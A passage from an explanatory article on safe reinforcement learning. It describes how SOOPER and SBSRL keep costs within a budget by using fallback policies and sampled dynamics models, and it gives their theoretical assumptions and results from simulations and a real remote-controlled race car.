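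Before each action, SOOPER adds up the cost so far, the cost of the action and the pessimistic cost of following the fallback policy from then on. It takes the action only if the total is below the budget. Suppose the van has finished four of its ten legs, and the pessimistic cost is 0.8 for a shortcut and 0.15 for each leg on the main road. If the van has braked hard once today, taking the shortcut now gives 1 + 0.8 + 5 × 0.15 = 2.55, which is below 3. If it has braked hard twice, the total is 3.55 and the van takes the main road. (SOOPER also discounts later costs, which the example leaves out.)

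Each new action leaves enough of the budget, on average, to finish the episode with the fallback policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode.

The software trains a policy inside its learned model to find new actions. Each simulated episode ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely get more reward by itself. A bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase, so the agent works on its task from the start.

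This allows a bound on regret during training of order Γ^(7/2)·√K, up to logarithms, where Γ measures how much K episodes can reveal about the dynamics. The bound is useful only if Γ grows more slowly than K^(1/7). The theorem also assumes that the best policy's expected cost is strictly below the budget and that, from every state, the fallback's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's. A fallback trained to be cautious on ordinary routes may not meet this second condition in unusual states.

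The practical version again uses several neural networks. In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the fallback under different dynamics from those it would face later, then ran each algorithm five times. They averaged cost over batches of 128 episodes and reported the highest batch average at any point in training. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any baseline that also did so. The highest batch average is stronger evidence of safety than an average over all of training, but it still averages cost within each batch.

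SOOPER was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simulator. Over five runs, the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the fallback, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout.

### Checking a policy against many sampled models

ActSafe's neural version and SOOPER both add a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost. Too large a penalty rules out good policies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL; Vignola, Lee and colleagues, ICML 2026) instead draws a fixed number of random dynamics models from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. As data arrive, the software trims each model to fit inside the current error bars.

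The guarantee assumes that at least one sampled model is within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The software also lowers the budget to cover the remaining difference. With ten steps, costs of at most 1, a four-dimensional state and noise of 0.1, it lowers the budget by 2,000ζ, so a safety gap of 2 requires ζ to be below 0.001.

Finding such a model by chance may take very many samples. Suppose a random function had a 5 per cent chance of staying within ζ of its average for each of the four state variables, and the bound on irregularity were 2. The formula would then require about two billion samples for a failure probability of 0.01. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. Their tests therefore do not check the theorem's guarantee directly.

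SBSRL also changes how the agent explores. The agent maximises predicted reward, but the error bars along its path must add up to at least a set threshold. If the most rewarding safe policy meets the threshold, the agent follows it. If no safe policy meets it, the model is accurate enough for all of them, and training ends. The final policy is close to the best one that the agent can reach by continuous changes through safe policies, so, as with SafeOpt, the agent can miss better policies in a separate safe region.

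In simulations with Gaussian processes, SBSRL met the constraint in every training iteration on the pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks, over five runs of each. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model violated it in some iterations. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

A neural version ran on a real race car, starting from recorded drives on the same hardware. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres. Over three runs, the neural version earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training. The ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL papers share several authors at ETH Zurich. The main tests with real cars used only five runs for SOOPER and three for SBSRL. The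 methods also learn in episodes, so a person may have to return the car to its starting position each time. Vignola and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.
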